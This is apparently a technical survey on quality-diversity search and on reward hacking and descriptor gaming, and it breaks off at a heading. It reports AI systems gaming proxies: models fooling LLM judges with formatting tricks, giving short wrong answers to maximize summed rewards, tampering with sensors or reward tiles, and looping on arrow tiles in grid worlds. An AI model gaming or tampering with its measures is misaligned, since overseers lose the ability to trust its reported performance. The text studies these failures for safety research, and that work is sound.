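*Robots that can adapt like animals* (Cully, Clune and colleagues, 2015) used MAP-Elites to help a six-legged robot walk after an injury. Each gait had 36 control parameters and was described by six numbers: the share of time each leg touched the ground. With five levels per leg, the archive had $5^6 = 15{,}625$ cells. MAP-Elites evaluated 40 million simulated gaits in about two weeks on one computer and filled roughly 13,000 cells, each with the fastest gait it found for that cell.

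When the real robot slows down, it uses this map to decide what to try:

1. It picks a gait with a high predicted speed, with some preference for gaits whose speed is uncertain, and measures how fast it actually walks.
2. It corrects its predictions for that gait and similar ones.
3. It stops once a tested gait reaches 90% of the highest speed it now predicts for any gait.

A Gaussian process, a statistical model that shares information between nearby points, makes the corrections. After one test, and leaving out measurement noise, the new prediction for gait $x$ is

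$$\mu(x) = P(x) + k(x, x_1)\,\big(v_1 - P(x_1)\big),$$

where $P$ is the speed in simulation, $v_1$ is the measured speed of the tested gait $x_1$, and $k$ is the similarity of the two gaits' descriptors, from 0 to 1. Suppose the map predicts 0.30 meters per second for a gait, but the damaged robot manages only 0.10. A gait with a similarity of 0.5 and a prediction of 0.28 drops to 0.18. A very different gait keeps its prediction of 0.25, so the robot will probably try that next. One failed test can thus rule out a whole family of gaits that rely on the broken leg.

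Cully and colleagues ran 240 tests on the physical robot, comparing the results with a standard gait designed by hand.

| Condition | Standard gait (m/s) | Median after adapting (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| One leg shortened by half | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| One leg without power | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| One leg missing | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Two legs missing | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| Makeshift repair to one leg | 0.12 | 0.30 |

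In the four damage conditions, the robot typically needed eight trials and 66 seconds to recover, although 5% of runs took longer than 134 seconds. The map was essential, since the same kind of optimization found no working gait when applied directly to the 36 parameters. The choice of descriptors mattered less. Results were similar even with six descriptors drawn at random from a list of 63.

The robot does not diagnose its damage, and nobody prepared a list of possible injuries. The team's *Press material for "Robots that can adapt like animals" (Nature cover)* recounts that the university once waxed the laboratory floor the day before an important visit, and the robot's usual gait stopped working. The robot found another gait in a few minutes. The search had even found a gait for the cell with no foot contact, in which the robot crawled on its elbows.

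### Getting past misleading rewards

An archive can also help a designer who wants only one solution. In *Overcoming Deceptive Rewards with Quality-Diversity*, Feiden and Garcke (2023) generated 100 small mazes and rewarded a simulated agent for how close it was to the exit after 72 steps, with full reward for reaching it. The agent could therefore get stuck in any dead end near the exit. They compared the reinforcement learning algorithm SAC with several evolutionary methods, averaging results over six repetitions.

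| Method | Found a solution at some point | Returned a solution at the end |
|---|---|---|
| SAC | 18.3% of mazes | 16.3% |
| Evolution strategy, reward only | 60% | 17.7% |
| Evolution strategy, novelty only | 64.2% | 19.7% |
| Evolution strategy, reward and novelty | 63.5% | 21.9% |
| MAP-Elites | 86.8–87.8% | 86.8–87.8% |
| Voronoi-Elites | 89.5–94.2% | 89.5–94.2% |

The ranges cover different descriptors, such as the agent's last position or its main directions of travel. Voronoi-Elites replaces the grid with an archive of fixed size. Whenever the archive overflows, the search takes the two solutions with the most similar behavior and deletes the worse one. Every 20 generations, it also shrinks the archive from 72 solutions to 20, which Feiden and Garcke found helped it explore.

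Part of MAP-Elites' advantage comes from storing good solutions. The reward-only evolution strategy found a solution in 60% of mazes but usually lost it. Saving the best attempt would fix that, but the strategy would still be far behind MAP-Elites, so the archive also improved exploration.

The QD score didn't predict which version would solve the most mazes. Among the MAP-Elites versions, the one that sorted agents by direction of travel had the highest score and the one that sorted them by last position had the lowest, yet both solved 86.8%.

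These were easy control problems, solved with networks of only two layers of 16 units, and Feiden and Garcke say it is difficult to extrapolate to complex ones. The reward was misleading along the route, but an agent could get full reward only by reaching the exit. If the highest reward instead goes to something the designer doesn't want, a search that is better at escaping dead ends may find it sooner.

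### Training one policy to follow requests

Thousands of separate policies are awkward to store and use. Grillotti, Faldor and colleagues (2024), in *Quality-Diversity Actor-Critic*, train a single policy that takes the desired descriptor $z$ as an input. For every $z$, the policy should solve

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi[\phi(s,a)] = z,$$

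where $\phi$ is a list of features measured at each step. If the features record which feet are on the ground, a request of $z = (0.1, 0.6)$ tells a two-legged robot to go as fast as it can with its first foot down 10% of the time and its second foot down 60%. This is a constrained problem of the kind covered earlier, with an exact target in place of a limit, and the method solves it with a Lagrange multiplier.

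In each episode, the program draws a random request and the agent tries to follow it. One network, $V(s,z)$, learns to predict future reward. Another, $\psi(s,z)$, learns to predict the discounted total of future features, so $(1-\gamma)\psi$ predicts their average. The policy then maximizes

$$(1-\lambda)\,V(s,z) \;-\; \lambda\,\big\|(1-\gamma)\,\psi(s,z) - z\big\|.$$

Each combination of state and request has its own multiplier $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, because some requests are much harder to follow than others.

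Predicting the average makes it possible to request that a foot be on the ground 60% of the time. A foot is either down (1) or up (0) at any moment. A simpler method would penalize the distance from 0.6 at every step, which is 0.4 when the foot is down and 0.6 when it is up. The agent would do best by never lifting the foot, for an average penalty of 0.4, because keeping it down 60% of the time would give an average penalty of 0.48. When Grillotti and colleagues tried this simpler penalty, the robots learned only gaits in which each foot was always or never on the ground.

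They report 15% more diverse behavior and 38% higher performance than earlier methods across six simulated walking tasks, where diversity means how closely the robots matched requests across the whole range. A four-legged robot could run backwards on request although it was rewarded for moving forward, which none of the three evolutionary methods in the comparison could achieve. A version with a fixed $\lambda$ could follow a smaller range of requests but performed about as well on those.

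Having many gaits available also helped when the researchers changed the environment without retraining. A simulated humanoid kept walking after its left knee motor failed completely. But a rival method did better overall on the knee test, and the basic version of the new method didn't seem able to adapt to changes in gravity.

The designer still has to choose the features. Wickman and colleagues avoid this choice by rewarding groups of policies for visiting states that a classifier can tell apart, but this gives the designer less control over the kind of variety that emerges.

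### Archives for language models

A program can easily measure foot contact but not whether a story is romantic, so *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* (2023) uses language models to evaluate stories. For stories about a spy and a politician, one model estimated the probability that each story was good and on topic, and rated it on two scales, from romance to horror and from happy to tragic ending. Another model wrote new stories by imitating a few from the archive.

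This search had a higher QD score than all four alternatives when the judging model scored the texts. The difference was smaller in human readers' ratings, with a QD score of 0.772 for the search and 0.767 for repeatedly prompting a model with the same three examples. The readers rated the quality of the search's individual texts slightly lower (3.9 versus 4.1).

In a similar test, GPT-4 wrote poems in 25 combinations of genre and tone. Rewriting poems from the archive achieved a QD score of 130, while 200 poems written without guidance scored 76. But when the search prompts specified a genre and tone, the search did about as well as asking for poems in random combinations. If a model can produce a behavior on request, a developer can fill the archive by asking. Search is more useful when nobody knows how to produce a behavior, as with the gaits of a damaged robot.

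Researchers have since put other things into archives. *DéjàQ* (2026) collects training problems for a language model that are hard but solvable. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models* (2026) searches for pairs of a reward function and a set of observations for the agent. It sorts the pairs by the number of observations and the complexity of the reward's code, and typically fills 15 to 20 cells from 30 candidates. *EliteReplay* (2026) and *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) apply quality-diversity to training language models themselves, where ordinary reward training tends to reduce variety.

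*QD-Rec* (2026) reports a problem with letting a language model decide what counts as new. Its archive of recommendations kept growing, but a separate measure of diversity barely changed after about 100 evaluations. This was probably because the model compared each new entry only with its nearest neighbors. Entries that differed slightly from their neighbors were added even though the archive already covered that region.

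Developers can also fill an archive with failures, keeping the worst case of each kind. Searching only for the most serious failure may produce many versions of the same one. In *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, Samvelyan (2024) built such an archive for an agent that plays a football video game. He divided the pitch into 160 cells by ball position, and the search kept the situations in each cell where the agent did worst compared with reference players. He also used the idea to find prompts that lead language models to give undesirable answers, and Meta used the method to test and improve the safety of its Llama 3 models.

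*Manifold of Failure* (2026) reports separate figures for the most severe failure, the average severity and the number of cells with a failure above a set level of severity. From a single total, a developer could not tell whether a model has one severe weakness or many mild ones. *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision-Language Models using RL* (2026) has no archive, but it also uses more than one measure, scoring a question-writing model on how often its questions cause mistakes and how varied they are.

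### Choosing from the map

The main benefit for whoever oversees a system is that they can compare options after the search has finished. Mouret and Clune describe a group that wanted soft robots to include a stiff, bone-like material, which ordinary searches rarely used. Rewarding bone might have produced robots with far too much of it, and nobody knew how much to ask for. An archive sorted by the amount of bone contains the best robot found at each level, so the designers can see how the amount affects performance before deciding.

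In the nine-cell archive, an overseer who wants to spare the robot's left foot can likewise see that the best gait with low left contact walks at 14 cm/s, while the fastest gait overall walks at 30 cm/s. With a weighted reward, finding this out would take several training runs with different penalties. The overseer can also switch to another gait later without new training.

This depends on the designer setting up the search well. *Autonomously Acquiring Robot Manipulation Skills with Language-Driven Quality-Diversity* (2026) describes choosing the success condition, quality measure and descriptors together as the main difficulty in designing such searches, and says it requires expert input. A person can't watch 13,000 gaits, so an overseer will mostly browse by the chosen descriptors.

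The overseer also sees only one solution per cell, the one with the highest score. Suppose the score is speed and two gaits have the same foot contacts. One walks at 24 cm/s and lands softly, while the other walks at 25 cm/s and stamps hard enough to wear out the robot's motors. The search discards the gentler gait before anyone looks at the map. A lucky measurement can also make the search discard a better solution, so some methods test stored solutions again, as *Parameter-Efficient Neuroevolution for Diverse LLM Generation* (2026) describes.

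The longer a search runs, the more strongly it optimizes the quality measure in every cell. In *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback*, the judging model's quality scores mostly agreed with human ratings, but the agreement weakened for texts that scored between 0.995 and 1. The paper suggests that reward hacking may be the cause, with some texts containing phrases that the model rated highly but people did not. A search that always keeps the higher-scoring text tends to favor such texts.

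## The argument that descriptors reduce reward hacking

Replacing a single reward with descriptors doesn't remove reward hacking, since even an archive of varied solutions can fill up with ones that exploit the quality measure. A more modest claim is that descriptors make hacking rarer or easier to catch. The argument for that claim has five premises:

1. People can state rates, ranges and examples more reliably than weights.
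2. An objective with a cap, a target or several parts puts less pressure on errors in any one measure.
3. When a descriptor breaks, someone can see it in the numbers.
4. The descriptors measure what the designer means.
5. Together, the descriptors cover everything that matters.

### Stating rates instead of weights

Roy and colleagues' video-game experiments showed that training can reach a stated rate more easily than a designer can find the right penalty weight, but they didn't show that people choose good rates. For a direct test, researchers could ask designers to specify the same task once with rates and once with penalty weights, train an agent from each specification, and have the designers judge the results without knowing which specification produced each agent.

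*Correlated Proxies* argues that constrained training "simply shifts the difficulty" to choosing constraints and weights. That may still be progress if constraints are easier to choose. A person can watch a robot and see whether it spends 1% of its time in lava, which isn't possible with a penalty weight of 40. But a number that is easy to state can still be wrong. Moskovitz and colleagues found the targets for their dialogue model by measuring quality, not by asking anyone, and the model did worse when the targets were off by 10%.

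### How optimization exposes errors

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when a language model optimizes a flawed measure. A reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for true human preferences. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, optimized language models against the smaller ones, and tracked the large model's score. It rose and then fell. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the original language model, the large model's score followed

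$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the method and the smaller reward model. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, best-of-$N$ sampling does best at $d = 2$ and has lost all its gains by $d = 4$. A system that stops at the right point therefore beats one that keeps optimizing, which is the basic case for targets. In these experiments, a KL penalty had the same effect as stopping training early.

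Researchers have since reduced the problem without eliminating it. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, retrained the reward model on the language model's latest answers over four rounds. Overoptimization shrank, but a little remained in every version they tried. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a model learned to fool a language-model judge with extra brackets and HTML tags. Either a KL penalty or a penalty on large gradients limited this. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a benchmark on which DeepSeek-V3 had an exploit rate of 0.6%, compared with 13.9% for R1-Zero, a related model trained with more reinforcement learning.

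An unreachable target can also create pressure to hack. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) shows that using one reward target for all prompts can lead to hacking. If the target is 0.9 and the best honest answer to a prompt scores 0.6, a model can get closer to the target only by exploiting the measure.

### Exploits under constraints

Lagrangian training doesn't stop an agent from exploiting the main reward. Suppose policy $\pi'$ exploits a flaw that gives it more reward than an honest policy $\pi$, without raising any measured cost. Then for every choice of multipliers $\lambda_k \ge 0$,

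$$J_R(\pi') - \sum_k \lambda_k \big(J_{C_k}(\pi') - d_k\big) \;>\; J_R(\pi) - \sum_k \lambda_k \big(J_{C_k}(\pi) - d_k\big).$$

For example, if the delivery robot's clock stops when it leaves a parcel at the wrong door, it can save time by doing so no matter how heavily the operator penalizes footpath use. With fixed multipliers, the agent maximizes the single reward $R - \sum_k \lambda_k C_k$, so it can still exploit flaws in that reward.

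A multiplier can even increase the reward for exploiting the cost measure. Suppose the robot can cover the sensor that detects the footpath. With a multiplier of 20 and a true footpath share of 50%, covering the sensor is worth as much as saving 10 minutes. If the operator tightens the limit and the multiplier rises to 40, covering the sensor is worth as much as saving 20 minutes.

Caps have one advantage over fixed penalties. Once the robot is well within its limit, the multiplier can fall to zero, which removes the incentive to reduce its measured footpath share further. A fixed penalty would keep pushing the share toward zero. The pressure on delivery time still remains unless the operator sets a target for that too.

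Splitting an objective into parts doesn't help much if training adds them up with fixed weights. In *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model equally for correct answers to math problems, proper formatting and keeping to a length limit. The model learned to give short, properly formatted wrong answers. Between training steps 35 and 40, its average total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 out of 3, while its accuracy reward fell from 0.258 to 0.090.

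Yuan and colleagues adjusted the weights during training, giving more weight to measures that were lagging, unstable or no longer improving. For a 4-billion-parameter model, average accuracy on three math benchmarks was 55.9% before training, 37.5% after training with fixed weights and 60.7% after training with their method. Lagrange multipliers might help in a similar way, since a multiplier grows while the model misses a required accuracy. However, *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) warns that each component added to guide an agent's learning gives the agent something else to exploit.

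### The unhackability theorem

Skalse and colleagues proved that, over the set of all stochastic policies, a proxy simpler than the true reward will rank some pair of policies in the wrong order. The only exceptions are trivial cases in which the two rewards rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value.

Their cleaning robot shows why randomness matters. Rewarding only the attic and bedroom, out of three equally valuable rooms, was safe when the robot either always or never cleaned each room. Now suppose it can clean a room on some days and not others:

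| Policy | Proxy reward per day | Value to the owner |
|---|---|---|
| Attic on 60% of days | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Attic on 50% of days, kitchen every day | 0.5 | 1.5 |

The proxy favors the first policy, although the second is worth more to the owner.

The general reason is that expected return is linear in the occupancy measure. Write the two rewards as vectors $r_1$ and $r_2$, keeping only the directions in which occupancies can change, and let $\theta$ be the angle between them. Then shift the occupancies slightly in the direction $v = r_1/|r_1| - r_2/|r_2|$. The returns change in proportion to

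$$r_1 \cdot v = |r_1|(1 - \cos\theta), \qquad r_2 \cdot v = -|r_2|(1 - \cos\theta).$$

Unless the vectors point the same way, the first return rises and the second falls. A small enough shift in this direction is always possible if a policy gives every action a nonzero probability.

It doesn't help to consider only policies that score close to the maximum on the proxy, or only nearly deterministic ones, because both sets still leave room for small shifts in every direction. With a finite set of policies, however, the designer can gradually change a reward until two policies tie, and stop before any pair swaps places. The result is a different reward that never reverses the original ranking. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition that Skalse and colleagues had missed, that the occupancy measures must not all lie on one line. If they do, any reward that doesn't treat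 all the policies equally has to rank them in one particular order or its exact reverse.

Even with a finite set, a particular proxy may be unsafe. If cleaning the attic, bedroom and kitchen is worth 1, 1.5 and 3 to the owner, a proxy that rewards each room equally favors cleaning the attic and bedroom over cleaning only the kitchen, although the owner prefers the kitchen by 3 to 2.5.

The theorem usually still applies to a reward maximized under a cap, because the remaining policies can still be varied slightly. An archive gives its overseer a finite list to choose from, but the search has already used a proxy to decide what goes on the list. The theorem doesn't apply to an agent that accepts any policy meeting its target, because it doesn't rank those policies. Some of them may still be bad.

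Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict" because training may never reach the policies on which two rewards disagree. They suggest constrained training and quantilizers as possible alternatives to maximizing a reward.

### Staying near a trusted policy

Another way to limit errors is to keep the agent near a base policy the designer trusts. *Correlated Proxies* studies proxy rewards that have correlation $r$ with the true reward across the states and actions the base policy visits. For instance, when people drive normally, high average speeds go with short travel times. An agent that maximizes average speed can break this link by blocking the ramps onto a highway. Traffic on the highway then moves freely, but the cars on the ramps never reach their destinations.

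Let $\Delta$ and $\tilde\Delta$ be the policy's gains over the base policy in true and proxy reward, each divided by that reward's standard deviation under the base policy. Then

$$\Delta \ge \frac{1}{r}\left(\tilde\Delta - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right), \qquad \chi^2 = \sum_{s,a} \frac{\rho^\pi(s,a)^2}{\rho^{\text{base}}(s,a)} - 1.$$

Chi-squared ($\chi^2$) measures how far the policy's occupancies have moved from the base policy's. With $r = 0.8$, a proxy gain of 1 and $\chi^2 = 1$, the true gain is at least 0.5. With the same $r$ and proxy gain but $\chi^2 = 4$, the bound is −0.25, so the true reward might have fallen. Training therefore maximizes the proxy minus a penalty on $\sqrt{\chi^2}$, which makes the base policy's behavior a soft target distribution.

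This penalty applies to the situations an agent reaches as well as its actions. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, an agent gave slightly less insulin than the base policy because the proxy counted its cost. Its actions stayed close to the base policy's, but the patient's glucose drifted far outside the healthy range. The table shows the true reward (higher is better) in four environments:

| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Glucose (thousands) | Pandemic policy | Chatbot |
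|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −72.6 | −12.26 | 16.37 |
| Proxy alone | −57.38 | −599.0 | −29.57 | 9.16 |
| Proxy with KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −73.4 | −12.20 | 16.81 |
| Proxy with $\chi^2$ penalty on occupancies | −1.15 | −47.6 | −11.17 | 16.94 |

The results use the best strength found for each penalty, which a designer who couldn't measure the true reward would have to guess.

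Sometimes no penalty weight makes the intended policy score best. In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) penalized divergence from a safe starting policy and looked for a weight that would favor the intended policy over both the safe policy and a hacking one. If the safe policy earns 10, the intended policy earns 12 at a divergence of 1, and the hacking policy earns 50 at a divergence of 5, no weight works, because it must be below 2 for the intended policy to beat the safe one and above 9.5 for it to beat the hacking one. In one of their four grid tasks, where a switch made a robot earn ten times as much for moving rocks as for moving diamonds, they found no suitable weight in any of ten runs. In the other tasks, the share of runs with a suitable weight ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the task, the type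 of divergence and how they built the policies.

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) instead trains against a worst-case reward and reports better worst-case performance than with the occupancy penalty. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, shows that a designer can't identify the most vulnerable method from its distance to the base policy alone, because an exploit may require only a small change in behavior, and the measure may stay accurate after a large one.

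### Rare but enormous errors

A KL penalty can fail completely if the proxy's error is occasionally enormous. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) writes the proxy as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is true quality and $X$ is the error. It calls a distribution heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values shrinks more slowly than any exponential.

Suppose the probability that the error exceeds $t$ is $t^{-3}$ for large $t$. Errors above 1,000 occur once in a billion answers. A policy that produces them in 1% of its answers raises the average error by about 10 or more, with a KL divergence from the base policy of only 0.15. A policy that produces errors above a million in one answer out of 100,000 also raises the average by about 10 or more, with a divergence of only 0.0003. If true quality is light-tailed, any improvement in it approaches zero as the divergence does.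 Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. A $\chi^2$ penalty would penalize both policies heavily, because their $\chi^2$ values are about 100,000 and 100 million.

The same problem can affect satisficing. Suppose an agent picks at random from the options whose proxy score is above a threshold. If the errors in the score are heavy-tailed and independent of true quality, a very high threshold mostly selects options with large errors. Kwa and colleagues proved that, under some further conditions on the tails, the average true quality of the selected options returns to that of the original distribution as the threshold rises. A satisficing agent therefore needs a moderate threshold.

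Rates avoid this failure because an indicator function can never exceed 1. However, a bound can hide important differences between outcomes. If a developer limits a trading agent's reward to between −1 and 1, the agent has no reason to avoid a huge loss more than a moderate one.

Kwa and colleagues tested two reward models, and both appeared to be light-tailed. When they searched for text with unusually high scores, they found that using the best example in 1% of answers would have raised the average reward by only about 0.02, at a KL divergence of about 13. But light tails don't guarantee good results if the errors depend on true quality. For example, if a measure makes large errors only on mediocre answers, the highest scores will go to mediocre answers. Kwa and colleagues suspect that this kind of dependence explains the decline in quality that Gao and colleagues found.

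### A capped reward that still failed

Capping the reward from an exploit doesn't always protect the task. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) trained agents in a small grid world to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The agents also had "needs" to see new views, pick things up and open doors. These needs grew over time, and an agent earned reward for reducing them. The total reward from needs in an episode couldn't exceed 0.75, the level of need at the start.

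Metoyer then added an action that reset the needs to zero. Agents learned the task in 71 of 80 runs without this action, but in only 2 of 80 with it. On each of 200 layouts, at least one successful route earned more than 0.75, so an agent could always earn more by finishing the task than by not finishing it, but the learning algorithm failed to find the better policy. With a penalty of 0.1 for each use of the reset action, agents learned the task in every run. These were small tasks with one learning algorithm, but they show that an exploit can disrupt learning even when it earns little reward.

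### Whether anyone reads the numbers

Separate measures can reveal a problem that a total hides. In Yuan and colleagues' math experiment, the total suggested that the model was improving while its accuracy was falling. The accuracy measure revealed the problem because it was reliable, but a descriptor that an agent is gaming looks good. For example, if the delivery robot covers its footpath sensor, the operator sees a perfect footpath score of 0%.

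To catch this, the operator needs a second measure that the exploit doesn't affect, such as complaints from pedestrians. Wahi reports a similar case in which a revised prompt raised the share of outputs that a language-model judge passed from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt had copied the judge's preferred vocabulary, and a separate measure of how precisely the system identified defects hadn't changed.

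These cases show what someone could have noticed, but not how often developers notice in practice. Tracking more descriptors can also produce more false alarms. If a team tracks 20 independent measures and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm at every check, about 64% of checks will set off at least one, and people may start ignoring the alarms. Researchers could test whether separate numbers help by planting broken descriptors in real training runs and comparing how quickly teams find them when they see each descriptor's value and when they see only the total.

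### Testing whether the descriptors are right

Researchers can test whether a descriptor measures what its designer means by comparing it with independent expert judgments before and after training. The traffic example shows that agreement before training isn't enough. Researchers can also search for behavior that meets the descriptor but lacks the intended property. Wang and colleagues describe a measure that scores a valid proof and a fabricated argument equally.

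It is harder to test whether the list of descriptors is complete, because nobody can measure a requirement they haven't thought of. Researchers could leave out a known requirement and measure how much the system's performance on it declines. They could also ask people who haven't seen the list to look for faults in the trained system. *EvalSafetyGap* notes that systems can neglect qualities missing from an evaluation without malicious intent. Skalse and colleagues cite a proof by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell that, under certain assumptions, optimizing only some of the features that matter can make the true reward arbitrarily low.

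## Behavior that fits the descriptor but not the intent

When the delivery robot covers its footpath sensor, it is gaming a descriptor. Descriptor gaming means meeting a stated descriptor while missing the property that the designer chose it to measure. Let $\mathbf{b}(\pi)$ be the measured descriptor of policy $\pi$, $B$ the values the designer accepts and $G$ the set of policies with the intended property. Descriptor gaming occurs when

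$$\mathbf{b}(\pi) \in B \quad \text{and} \quad \pi \notin G.$$

A system can fit a descriptor but not its intent even when it isn't maximizing anything, so this can happen with caps, targets and target distributions. The system doesn't have to intend the mismatch either. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, tested language models in small grid worlds, one of which has a tile that can shut the agent down. A hidden safety score rewards agents that don't resist the shutdown. Qwen3-235B-Thinking averaged 41.27, about as high as an agent can get, but its written reasoning showed that it walked into the tile because it had mistaken it for an object to collect. A second descriptor, such as how often the model correctly explains what the tile does, would have distinguished this misunderstanding from acceptance of being shut down.

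### Unexpected ways to meet a measure

In the six-legged robot's archive, the cell for no foot contact held a gait in which the robot crawled on its elbows. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2020), a collection of researchers' first-hand accounts, reports that the team had thought this cell impossible to fill. The video showed that the simulated robot had flipped onto its back and kept its feet in the air. It met the 0% contact requirement only because the program ignored the first few tenths of a second, to measure the settled gait rather than the starting position.

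Whether this counts as gaming depends on what the descriptor was for. The team used foot contact to get a wide variety of gaits, and walking on elbows adds variety. Lehman and colleagues list this gait among the valid surprises, separately from the exploited bugs. But an engineer who had asked for low foot contact to get a leaping robot would have been disappointed. A second descriptor recording how long any part of the body touches the ground would have distinguished leaping from crawling.

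In another experiment in the collection, MAP-Elites searched for ways to move a small box to as many places on a table as possible with a robot arm. The researchers then disabled the gripper so that it could not open or close, expecting the arm only to push the box around clumsily. The search found movements that hit the box in a way that forced the gripper open, after which the arm gripped the box firmly and carried it. Recording whether the gripper opened would have revealed this immediately, but researchers have little reason to record that when they believe they have disabled the gripper.

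Sometimes a second measurement takes less foresight. One researcher in the collection evolved software to brake landing aircraft with a cable, scoring it partly on low mechanical stress. The search produced software that applied a force too large for the simulator to store, so the recorded force rolled over to zero and earned a perfect score. The force can also be calculated from the plane's mass and how quickly it slows. A 10-tonne plane that slows from 60 meters per second to a stop in 3 seconds needs an average force of 200,000 newtons, so a recorded force of zero must be wrong.

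Çağatan and Zhao found a simpler exploit in a grid world called Boat Race, where arrow tiles give reward and are supposed to lead the agent around a track. In one run, GPT-5-mini ended up repeatedly stepping onto an arrow tile and straight back off it. Counting completed laps would have caught this. The prompts didn't state the goal, so the researchers also told one model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, to complete laps. Its hidden score rose from −9.06 to 21.96, but Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored 48.42 without that instruction, so the unclear task explains only part of the failure.

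### Tampering with the measurement

An agent can also interfere with the measurement, as the delivery robot does when it covers its sensor. In Tomato Watering, another of the grid worlds, an agent earns reward for tomatoes that look watered, and stepping on a certain tile makes them all look watered. GPT-5-mini's observed reward averaged 13.26, but its hidden score, which counts the tomatoes that are actually watered, was only 3.41. Qwen3-235B-Instruct scored 5.01 on both. A useful second descriptor in this case is one the agent can't alter, such as a soil moisture reading.

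When Çağatan and Zhao trained smaller models with reinforcement learning on tasks from this set, observed reward rose but the hidden score did not keep up. They attribute this to poor exploration. The models could already find a strategy that earned some reward, and they settled on it before trying anything safer. Neither larger models, up to 14 billion parameters, nor prompts that encouraged exploration solved the problem.

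If poor exploration is the cause, a search for varied behavior should do better. Researchers at the University of Oslo tested such searches on tasks where an agent could tamper with its reward. Algorithms that searched for varied behavior kept safe solutions more often, but tampering still limited what they learned.

An archive's diversity can protect a safe solution that scores lower than an unsafe one. Suppose an honest policy scores 20 and a tampering policy scores 100. An ordinary search for the highest score discards the honest policy. An archive keeps both if they fall into different cells, for instance because one descriptor records how close the agent goes to the sensor. If the descriptors put both in the same cell, the archive keeps only the tampering policy because it scores higher. Even when the archive keeps both, somebody has to recognize that the lower-scoring policy is the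 one to use.

### Archives full of lucky solutions

Some solutions meet a descriptor by luck. Sensors are noisy, and a robot may start each run in a slightly different position, so the same gait can get different results on different runs. Suppose 100 gaits in one cell all average 20 cm/s, with a standard deviation of 5 cm/s between runs, and MAP-Elites tests each of them once. It keeps the gait with the highest measured speed, which will be about 32.5 cm/s on average. Over repeated tests, that gait will average 20 cm/s.

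Chance can also fill cells that should be empty. Suppose a gait has its left foot on the ground 50% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points between runs. In the earlier nine-cell grid, "high" contact meant more than two thirds of the time, which this gait will reach on about 5% of runs. If the search tests 50 such gaits once each, the chance that it records at least one as high contact is 91%.

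Flageat and Cully (2023), in *Uncertain Quality-Diversity*, explain that MAP-Elites tends to keep such solutions because a lucky score is hard to beat. The final archive can consist mostly of solutions that were lucky once. Grillotti, Flageat and colleagues (2023), in *Don't Bet on Luck Alone*, call this an illusory archive. To find out how much of an archive is real, researchers build a corrected one:

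1. They run every stored solution many more times.
2. They take the average or median of its quality and of each descriptor.
3. They put the solutions into an empty archive according to these new values.
4. They calculate coverage and the QD score from the new archive.

Earlier studies took the average of 50 runs per solution, while Flageat and Cully take the median of 512. In the example, the recorded speed would fall from 32.5 to about 20 cm/s, and the gait that reached "high" contact by luck would move back to "middle", leaving its old cell empty.

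A corrected archive reveals the problem but doesn't prevent it. The obvious fix is to test every new solution several times before deciding whether to keep it. With 25 runs each, the standard deviation of the average speed falls from 5 to 1 cm/s, so the best of the 100 gaits would measure about 22.5 cm/s instead of 32.5, but this takes 25 times as many runs. Flageat and Cully propose versions that need fewer runs, including one that tests every stored solution again in each round, so a lucky solution stays only if it keeps getting lucky results. An older method, Deep-Grid, keeps several solutions in each cell and lets new solutions replace any of them. Lucky solutions don't last long, but the search also has trouble settling on the best ones.

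Repeated tests can still hide an unreliable solution. Suppose a robot keeps its left foot down throughout half of its runs and up throughout the other half. Its average contact is 50%, so it belongs in the "middle" cell even after correction, although no single run fits there. Grillotti and colleagues deal with this using a method called ARIA, which adjusts solutions after the main search has finished. If $C$ is the target cell, $\mathbf{c}$ its center, $f$ the quality of a run, $f_{\min}$ the lowest possible quality and $\mathbf{d}$ the measured descriptor, ARIA scores each run as

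$$o = \begin{cases} f & \text{if } \mathbf{d} \in C, \\ f_{\min} - \|\mathbf{d} - \mathbf{c}\| & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Any run inside the cell scores at least as well as any run outside it, so a solution has to land there reliably to get a high average. ARIA then uses the improved solutions as starting points to fill neighboring empty cells. On three test tasks, it raised the quality and coverage of existing archives by at least 50%. Its best versions also had QD scores 30% higher than those of standard methods.

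Lucky solutions are the only kind of failure here that the designer can catch without a new descriptor. The designer can find most of them by measuring the same descriptor again, and the rest by looking at the spread between runs.

### A penalty that hid the behavior

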